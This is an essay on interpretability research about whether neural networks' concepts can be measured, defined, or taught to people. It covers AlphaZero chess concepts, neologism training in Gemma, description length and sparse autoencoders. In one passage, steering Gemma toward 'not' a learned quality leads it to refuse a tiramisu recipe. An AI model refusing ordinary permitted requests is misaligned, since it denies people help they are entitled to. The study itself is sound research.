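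The third test is intervention. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged pattern in his vision, when he cycled through a certain forest in bright sun. The aura reliably indicated the forest, but treating it would have changed nothing about the trees. If chemists could control how proteins fold by changing a pattern that a network had found in them, that pattern would be more than an artefact. This test suits proteins better than photographs, because altering any part of a photograph, even the animal's ears, does not change the animal itself. Researchers would have to change the animal or the scene and see whether the pattern changes too.

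Buckner also accepts that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. An exposure setting that reveals which hospital took an X-ray is an artefact to a doctor, but an auditor may want to find it.

### Seeing, measuring and grasping

For a specification, it matters less whether people can see a property than whether they can check it without the network.

Some properties are invisible to people but easy to measure. An instrument can record the wavelengths that a bird's feathers reflect, and a program can calculate the brightness of the ring around the optic disc in a retinal photograph. Networks can also learn to classify images from their finest detail alone, which software can isolate and amplify. For properties like these, researchers can write an ordinary measurement rule. People can't apply the rule by eye, but they can apply it with instruments or software without having to trust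 the network.

People can measure some other properties but can't grasp them as a unit. Goh constructed one for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He broke the images into simple patterns and found that no single pattern was both fragile and very useful. But when he added up all the fragile patterns, each with the sign that favoured the right class, the total was both fragile and useful. Anyone with the list of patterns can calculate that total exactly, and a solver could reason about it. But a person reading the list could not tell whether it describes trucks or the roads behind them. Buckner speculates that the patterns that help networks predict how proteins fold, which are spread across the whole molecule, may be similar.

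For the remaining properties, no independent measurement is known. The 43.7% in the relabelling experiment shows that the altered images contain something useful, but the only known way to detect it is to run a network. A specification would have to include that network, as the activation patterns for handwritten digits do, so it could not serve as an independent check. Much of what networks use to recognise race in X-rays also still has no known independent measurement. Data alone may not be enough to identify such a property. Nakkiran points out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real data, so the two differ only on images that never occur naturally.

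A property can leave this group if someone finds a way to measure it, as researchers partly did for sex in retinal photographs. Engineers can also train a network to rely less on fragile properties, but Ilyas and colleagues' robust network was less accurate than the ordinary one on normal CIFAR-10 images (90.8% versus 95.3%). The metamers of robust networks are still hard for people to recognise, which suggests that such training removes only some of the differences from human perception.

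## Can people learn a network's concept without being able to define it?

Nobody knows how to measure some of the properties that networks use, so nobody can write rules for them. People might still learn to recognise them from examples, as children learn what a dog is by seeing dogs. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's had a written description as well as practice pairs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used only examples in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched AlphaZero for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They couldn't use probes like those of McGrath and colleagues because such probes need labelled positions.

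### Finding a concept without labels

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes a method that uses AlphaZero's preferences in place of labels. From a given position, the researchers compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search rates highest with lines it rates lower. They assume that some concept explains the choice, and that a direction v in one of the network's layers represents it. If z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of an inferior line, they look for the v that minimises

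Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Minimising the sum pushes most weights to zero, so the direction involves few units. In practice, the inequality needs a margin, because setting every weight to zero would otherwise satisfy it.

Suppose a layer has two units. Their activity is (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the inferior one. If the signal has to be at least 1 higher along the preferred line at each step, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0). It uses only the first unit because the second doesn't help separate the two lines.

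Many directions will separate a single pair of lines, so the researchers add more inferior lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. They reverse the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, and ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally.

The researchers searched for concepts using positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker one. They searched layers 19 and 23 because they estimated that the activity in those layers spans more independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games than for positions from grandmasters' games. The estimates for layer 19 were 8,269 and 7,857, respectively, and the gap in layer 23 was similar.

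### Teachable and new

Most of the directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They collected prototypes, which are positions where the preferred line again has the higher signal along v. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

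Student networks improved much more with prototypes than with random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes taught them as much about a concept as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But the prototypes also made them better at random positions, so they taught more than the concept alone. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers reconstruct v as closely as possible from k directions typical of human games, then from k directions typical of AlphaZero's games. They keep v only if the second reconstruction is closer for every k they try. This removes another 27.1%. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

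A concept that passes the novelty test is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but human players may still know it and rarely use it. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, especially because their method gives no written description of the concepts it finds.

### Four grandmasters

All four players had held world championship titles of some kind. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

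| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. That weakness lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which would lose if the pawn had not moved. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

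Schut and colleagues write that this concept seems to involve using tactical motifs based on the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. That description would fit a large part of good chess, and they admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also linked the direction to the known concepts of controlling space and recapturing pieces. The description and these links are clues to the concept's meaning, but nobody could use them to decide whether a new position is an example.

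### How much the study can support

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error is too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so with this pattern of gains and losses the standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain could still be significant at that value. But if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

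A bigger problem is that the researchers describe no control group. The players may have learned that the puzzles reward strange moves and searched for those. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less of a concern with top players, who routinely look for unusual ideas. They could still have had another group of players study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, the comparison they made with the student networks. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. They call the study a proof of concept, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

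The test also only required players to find AlphaZero's move, which a grandmaster can sometimes do by calculation, without recognising the concept that the position shares with others. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test of how accurately people have learned a machine's concept, in which they predict whether it applies to new cases and researchers compare their answers with the machine's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that the strongest test of an AI's teaching is whether people can then solve problems that they couldn't solve before. The grandmasters' study is closer to this test than to the prediction test.

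Go provides further evidence that people can learn from game-playing networks. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research that found human players improved after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, introduced unconventional strategies. Their improvement doesn't show which concepts they learned, or whether they learned concepts at all rather than good moves for particular situations.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study that made the kind of comparison the chess experiment lacked. Participants tried to learn a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. One group learned on its own from examples, another received explanations generated with a language model, and a third received short explanations by experts. The generated explanations were not good enough to teach the strategy, even though measures of their quality had suggested they would be. So adding an explanation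 to examples doesn't necessarily help people learn.

### New words for machine concepts

Examples can teach a concept, but people also need a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They argue that familiar words encourage researchers to see human concepts in networks. If a unit responds to roughly what people call sentiment, a new name reminds researchers that it probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has found yet. People can also combine a new word with ordinary ones, for example to ask for an answer that has the property the word names but is short.

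One objection to coining new words is that a long description can express anything a new word can. Hewitt and colleagues reply that even if this is true, using long descriptions would be impractical, as it would be to talk about houses without the word "house". This is a good argument for having names, but it doesn't explain how people would learn what the names mean.

Their method teaches a language model a new word. The researchers give the word its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, and put the word in requests such as "Give me a … answer". For each request, they supply one answer that has the desired property and one that doesn't, and train the model to favour the first. Training changes only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

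Three small experiments tested this on Gemma, Google's family of open models. Two of them used new words to teach the model human concepts. In one, Gemma never met a length requirement when asked in ordinary words, but did so much more often with a new word for keeping to a required length. The other used a new word for diversity when Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. The new word raised this chance substantially.

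The third experiment went the other way, from machine to human. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and rated them, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma wrote effusively and rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers that were meant to be "extremely not" the new word averaged 3.2, and in one Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. Because Gemma gives almost everything a 4, these ratings show that the word affects quality as Gemma judges it, but not that it produces better answers than usual. Nobody tested whether people could learn the concept from such answers.

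### Asking the model what the word means

A follow-up tried to recover definitions. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts and asked Gemma to describe them. It could often do so, although its training had included no descriptions. To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured

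(score − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

A result of 100% means that the description changes the answers as much as the training examples called for. The table shows four of the concepts and the average for all seven:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
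| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some descriptions worked without making sense to people. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Two models can therefore share an association that a person would not guess, and a reader who took "lack" in its ordinary sense would misunderstand the concept.

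A description can also pass the test by causing the behaviour without correctly specifying the concept. The long description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to refuse to engage fully with the question. Such replies count as wrong, which explains the score of 127%. But someone who learned the concept from this description would not recognise a fluent answer with a false date as an example.

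In another experiment, the concept had no everyday description. The researchers trained a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. Gemma had learned another model's concept from examples, much as the grandmasters were meant to, but checking its answers still required running Gemini.

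Later work has mostly used new words to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses them to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for an unwanted trait, makes that word the entire system prompt during further training, and removes it before people use the model. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a word on definitions instead of examples, which is only possible for concepts that somebody has already defined.

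### Relying on a category nobody has defined

If a grandmaster has really learned one of AlphaZero's concepts, she can apply it without the network, explain parts of it and reach a different judgment from the network's about a new position. A probe offers less, because it is a list of weights that nobody can question. But when her judgment differs from AlphaZero's output, there is still no definition to show which of them misapplies the concept. Her judgment is a second unspecified recogniser, much like the specification network for stop signs that Xie and colleagues proposed. She also learned from AlphaZero's own examples, so she may have picked up its mistakes. Chess players can at least test a move by playing on, but there is no such test for whether a photograph shows a pedestrian.

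A defender of teaching by example can reply that people learn most of their categories this way and rely on them in serious matters. Doctors who grade lung disease caused by dust compare each X-ray with standard images published by the International Labour Organization. Zoologists tie the name of a species to a preserved specimen and argue about which other animals belong to that species. In 1964, Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court declined to define hard-core pornography, but wrote that he knew it when he saw it. The Court later adopted a three-part test, but parts of it, such as whether material is "patently offensive", still depend on judgment.

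These fields also measure how well judges agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two players each pick out 10 of 100 positions as examples of a concept, with only two in common. They agree on 84 positions, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so κ is only 0.11.

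A category can be reliable enough to use even if no one has defined it. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster different concepts, so their results can't show whether two players would have learned the same thing. A better experiment would teach one concept to several people separately, then measure how well they agree with each other and with the network on new cases.

However, agreement between people is weaker evidence when the category comes from a network. Two doctors who have studied the same X-rays tend to extend what they learned in similar ways, partly because they have similar eyes and brains. A network may extend the same examples differently. For instance, it can classify an altered image differently from the original even when people can't tell the two apart. People who learned the concept from a pedestrian detector could therefore agree almost perfectly with each other,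 and with the detector on every ordinary street scene, but fail to predict what it does with an unusual one. Researchers would have to include unusual scenes in the test to find out.

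## Does a short and faithful description always exist?

People may have to learn some concepts from examples because no definition is short enough to use. A faithful description always exists, since a network's weights reproduce all of its outputs, but those weights can number in the millions. It is unclear whether a much shorter description would be nearly as faithful.

### Categories without a shared property

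In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but there are none when a child throws a ball against a wall. Games also differ in whether they depend on skill, like chess, or luck, like roulette. He found only overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and gait among relatives, and called this family resemblance. Any feature that all games share, such as being an activity, is also shared by many things that aren't games.

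The category "pedestrian" may have no short and faithful description. A walking adult seen from the front, a wheelchair user seen from the side and a child under an umbrella may have no visible property in common that cyclists and lampposts lack.

However, a category based on family resemblance can still have an explicit rule, even if its members share no single property. Suppose four things have the properties ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. No property belongs to all four, but the rule "at least three of A, B, C and D" covers them all. A rule that Towell and Shavlik extracted from their network has this form and requires at least two of three inputs.

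Failing to find a definition doesn't prove that none exists. The philosopher Bernard Suits later argued that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, though critics doubt that this definition covers games of make-believe. Even if Suits is right, no camera can measure whether an obstacle is unnecessary, so his definition would face the grounding problem.

### Thousands of weak cues

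A network may also combine so many weak cues that no short list of them closely reproduces its output. Suppose it takes a majority vote among 10,000 independent cues, each of which favours the right answer only 51% of the time. That vote is right about 98% of the time, but a vote among any 100 of the cues is right only about 58% of the time, so a description of those 100 would explain very little of the network's accuracy.

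Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that have to work in roughly this way. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process an image in small square patches. Most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters, which let each layer draw on a wider area than the one before, become 1 × 1 filters. For each patch p, the network computes a list of 2,048 features, h(p). The score for class c is the average evidence over all n patches:

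score(c) = (1/n) Σ w_c · h(p)

This sum does not depend on the positions of the patches. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

On ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, BagNets with patches of 33 × 33 pixels ranked the right class among their top five for 87.6% of images. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

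This design makes it easy to see which parts of an image provided the evidence. The best evidence for a tench, a kind of fish, often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph. The strength of each patch's evidence mattered little. Brendel and Bethge replaced it with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and with some thresholds accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. "Count the patches whose evidence for tench exceeds the threshold" is therefore a short and fairly faithful description of the last step. But it leaves out how a deep network computes that evidence from the 3,267 numbers in each patch.

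BagNets show that local cues are enough for this accuracy, but the evidence that ordinary networks rely on them is mixed. The 33-pixel BagNet's scores correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, an ordinary image classifier. When Brendel and Bethge covered several parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of covering each part alone. But deeper and more accurate networks relied more on combinations of distant parts.

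Burgert and colleagues' shuffled images also suggest that ResNet50 needs more than small patches. It lost most of its accuracy when the images were shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid, even though the pieces were slightly larger, relative to the image, than the largest BagNet patches. But the shuffling also created false edges and cut through many of the small patterns that a BagNet would use.

### Counting the bits

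Description length makes the trade-off between brevity and fidelity exact. Suppose a network answers yes or no for each of N images, and a rule disagrees with it on k of them. Anyone who has the rule and a list of the k exceptions can reproduce all the network's answers. The total length in bits is

L = L(rule) + log₂ C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of N. For example, one exception among four images can be in four places, so listing it takes 2 bits. For large N, the cost of the list is close to N × H(k/N), where

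H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table gives this cost for one million images:

| Disagreement with the network | Exceptions | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 286,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 81,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11,000 |

Reducing disagreement from 5% to 1% saves about 205,000 bits. A longer rule that achieves this therefore shortens the total description only if it adds fewer than 205,000 bits, or about 26 kilobytes, which is about 4,500 words of plain text. A rule can meet this limit and still be far too long for a person to use. Most people wouldn't read 4,500 words to learn what counts as a pedestrian, and nobody could keep them all in mind while looking at a photograph.

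The result also depends on the number of images. For one million images, a list of the network's answers takes at most a million bits, much less than the 400 million bits needed for the network's 25 million 16-bit weights, but the list gives no answers for new images. With 100 million images, reducing disagreement from 5% to 1% would save about 2.6 megabytes, so a much longer rule would be worthwhile. The measure also gives every exception the same weight, whether the rule misses a child or a mannequin.

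A counting argument also shows that a short faithful description doesn't always exist. There are 2^1,000,000 possible sets of yes-or-no answers for a million images, but fewer than 2^100,000 descriptions shorter than 100,000 bits, so almost every set of answers has no description that short. A trained network's answers are far more orderly than a random set, so this argument doesn't show whether a pedestrian detector has a short description. Finding a short rule would show that one exists, but a failed search would prove little, especially if the rule depends on properties that people don't perceive.

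### What sparse autoencoders leave open

A sparse autoencoder might shorten a description by replacing the activity of many units with a few named directions, but its reconstruction is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activity unexplained. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders with 6,144 directions on the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP, and these left about 10% unexplained. The DINOv2 layer represents a photograph as 257 lists of numbers, and an average of 552 directions were active on each, so a full account of one photograph in that layer would involve about 142,000 feature strengths.

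The part of a layer's activity that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear function of the layer's activity to predict about half of this error and over 90% of its size. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble in the same contexts as smaller ones, so increasing their size may not solve the problem. Engineers could use the predicted size of the error to estimate when a description is incomplete, even without knowing what it leaves out.

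A bigger dictionary also contains different entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) inserted directions from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of them improved its performance, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Leask also trained an autoencoder on the directions of another, and found that those directions were often combinations of directions from a smaller dictionary. For example, "red octagon" might be a single entry in a large dictionary and the sum of "red" and "octagon" in a small one. A description's length therefore depends partly on the choice of dictionary.

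Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the directions in two dictionaries to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a direction as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner and the weights that detect the two features also met that threshold.

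Two dictionaries of about 33,000 directions for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their directions. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 directions shared only 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of directions appeared in only one. Some of those had verbal descriptions that predicted their activity well, so an accurate description doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same feature. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a penalty on active directions, as in the earlier formula, overlapped more than a newer type.

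The disagreement may matter less than it appears from these figures. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that most directions recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable directions damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable directions.

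The unstable directions also covered much the same part of the layer's activity in every run. Similarly, two surveyors would give different coordinates for the same field if one measured distances north and east and the other measured north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues could build a more stable dictionary by pooling the directions that recur.

A dictionary can reconstruct accurately and still be unstable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with others trained on up to 500 million tokens. One type, trained on Gemma-2-2B, reconstructed nearly as well with 5 million tokens as with the full data, but only 2% of its directions matched those of the full-data version. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

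Li tested whether matching features also have the same effect. Li removed a feature from an image network's activity, separately removed its match from another training run's dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output:

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change caused by removing the original feature, and δ′ is the change caused by removing its match. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A match whose removal had the same effect at half the strength would barely pass. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, while none passed when Li shuffled the matches. So a claim such as "removing the wheel feature makes the network miss trucks" could be true with one dictionary and false with another.

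### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits leave a similar choice open. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can write XOR as

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

or as

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The network had two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly without the rest of the network. On average, there were 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates. That makes over 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms scored perfectly on a swapping test like the one used in causal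 abstraction.

The number of explanations grew with network size and fell when the network had to learn several tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are all far smaller than modern ones, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

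In language models, circuits that look different sometimes do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C must continue with D. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same group also returned different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search.

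*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for variants of one task had few connections in common and could do poorly on each other's variants, so the differences between them do seem to matter. A model may therefore handle what people regard as one task in several ways, and a faithful description would have to include them all.

A circuit's level of detail also affects how consistent it is across examples and how specific it is to a task. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components recur across examples but look much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single units differ between tasks but also vary from one example to the next.

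Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 units in three small language models. One question led from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the answer, Scar. Copying the 12 units' activity from a question about the main character made the models prefer "Simba". One to eight units were enough on the questions where this kind of change worked. In 17 of 28 cases, two subsets that shared no units could each change the preferred answer. The sample is small, and Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' scores without checking the text the models would produce. Still, a researcher who found only one of the subsets could easily mistake it for the only part that matters.

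### Which objections have an answer?

If a faithful description is too long to read, a machine can still check it. A computer could easily compare a 26-kilobyte rule with the network on a million images, and compact proofs can use an explanation to guarantee a level of accuracy on every input in a set. Mathematicians accept the proof of the four-colour theorem, although a computer had to check hundreds of cases, because the theorem itself fits in a sentence. For a pedestrian detector, both the specification and the proof would be long. A machine could show that the specification matches the network, but people would still have to judge whether it matches what the designers intended.

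Family resemblance matters less if a specification states only necessary conditions. Pedestrians can all be less than 8 feet tall without sharing any property that sets them apart from everything else. Such conditions can also be short, and if they use only measurable quantities, they don't depend on a dictionary or a circuit. But they can be too easy to satisfy. A network that never detected anyone would meet the requirement that everything it labels "pedestrian" is less than 8 feet tall.

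Layered definitions can make a long description easier to follow, because each step can be short even if the whole is not. The curve detectors are layered in this way, with edges forming lines and lines forming curves. Layers can also save space, since one definition of "wheel" would serve for cars, trucks and bicycles. But errors accumulate across steps, so if a definition has ten steps, each right 99% of the time with independent errors, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. Layers also don't help with BagNets until someone can break down "looks like part of a tench" into simpler steps. And if the intermediate terms come from a sparse autoencoder, they may change from one training run to the next.

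Having several valid circuits is less of a problem for a specification than for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. The two formulas for XOR are true for the same inputs, so either can serve as the specification. But the choice matters to engineers who want to change the network, because removing one part may not stop a behaviour that another part can also produce.

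None of these replies resolves the problem of the unexplained error of sparse autoencoders, because a description can't include a feature that the dictionary lacks. Engineers can at least measure the effect of this error by replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recording the images for which the model's answer changes. They could then add those images to the list of exceptions, but they would still have to work out what the images have in common.
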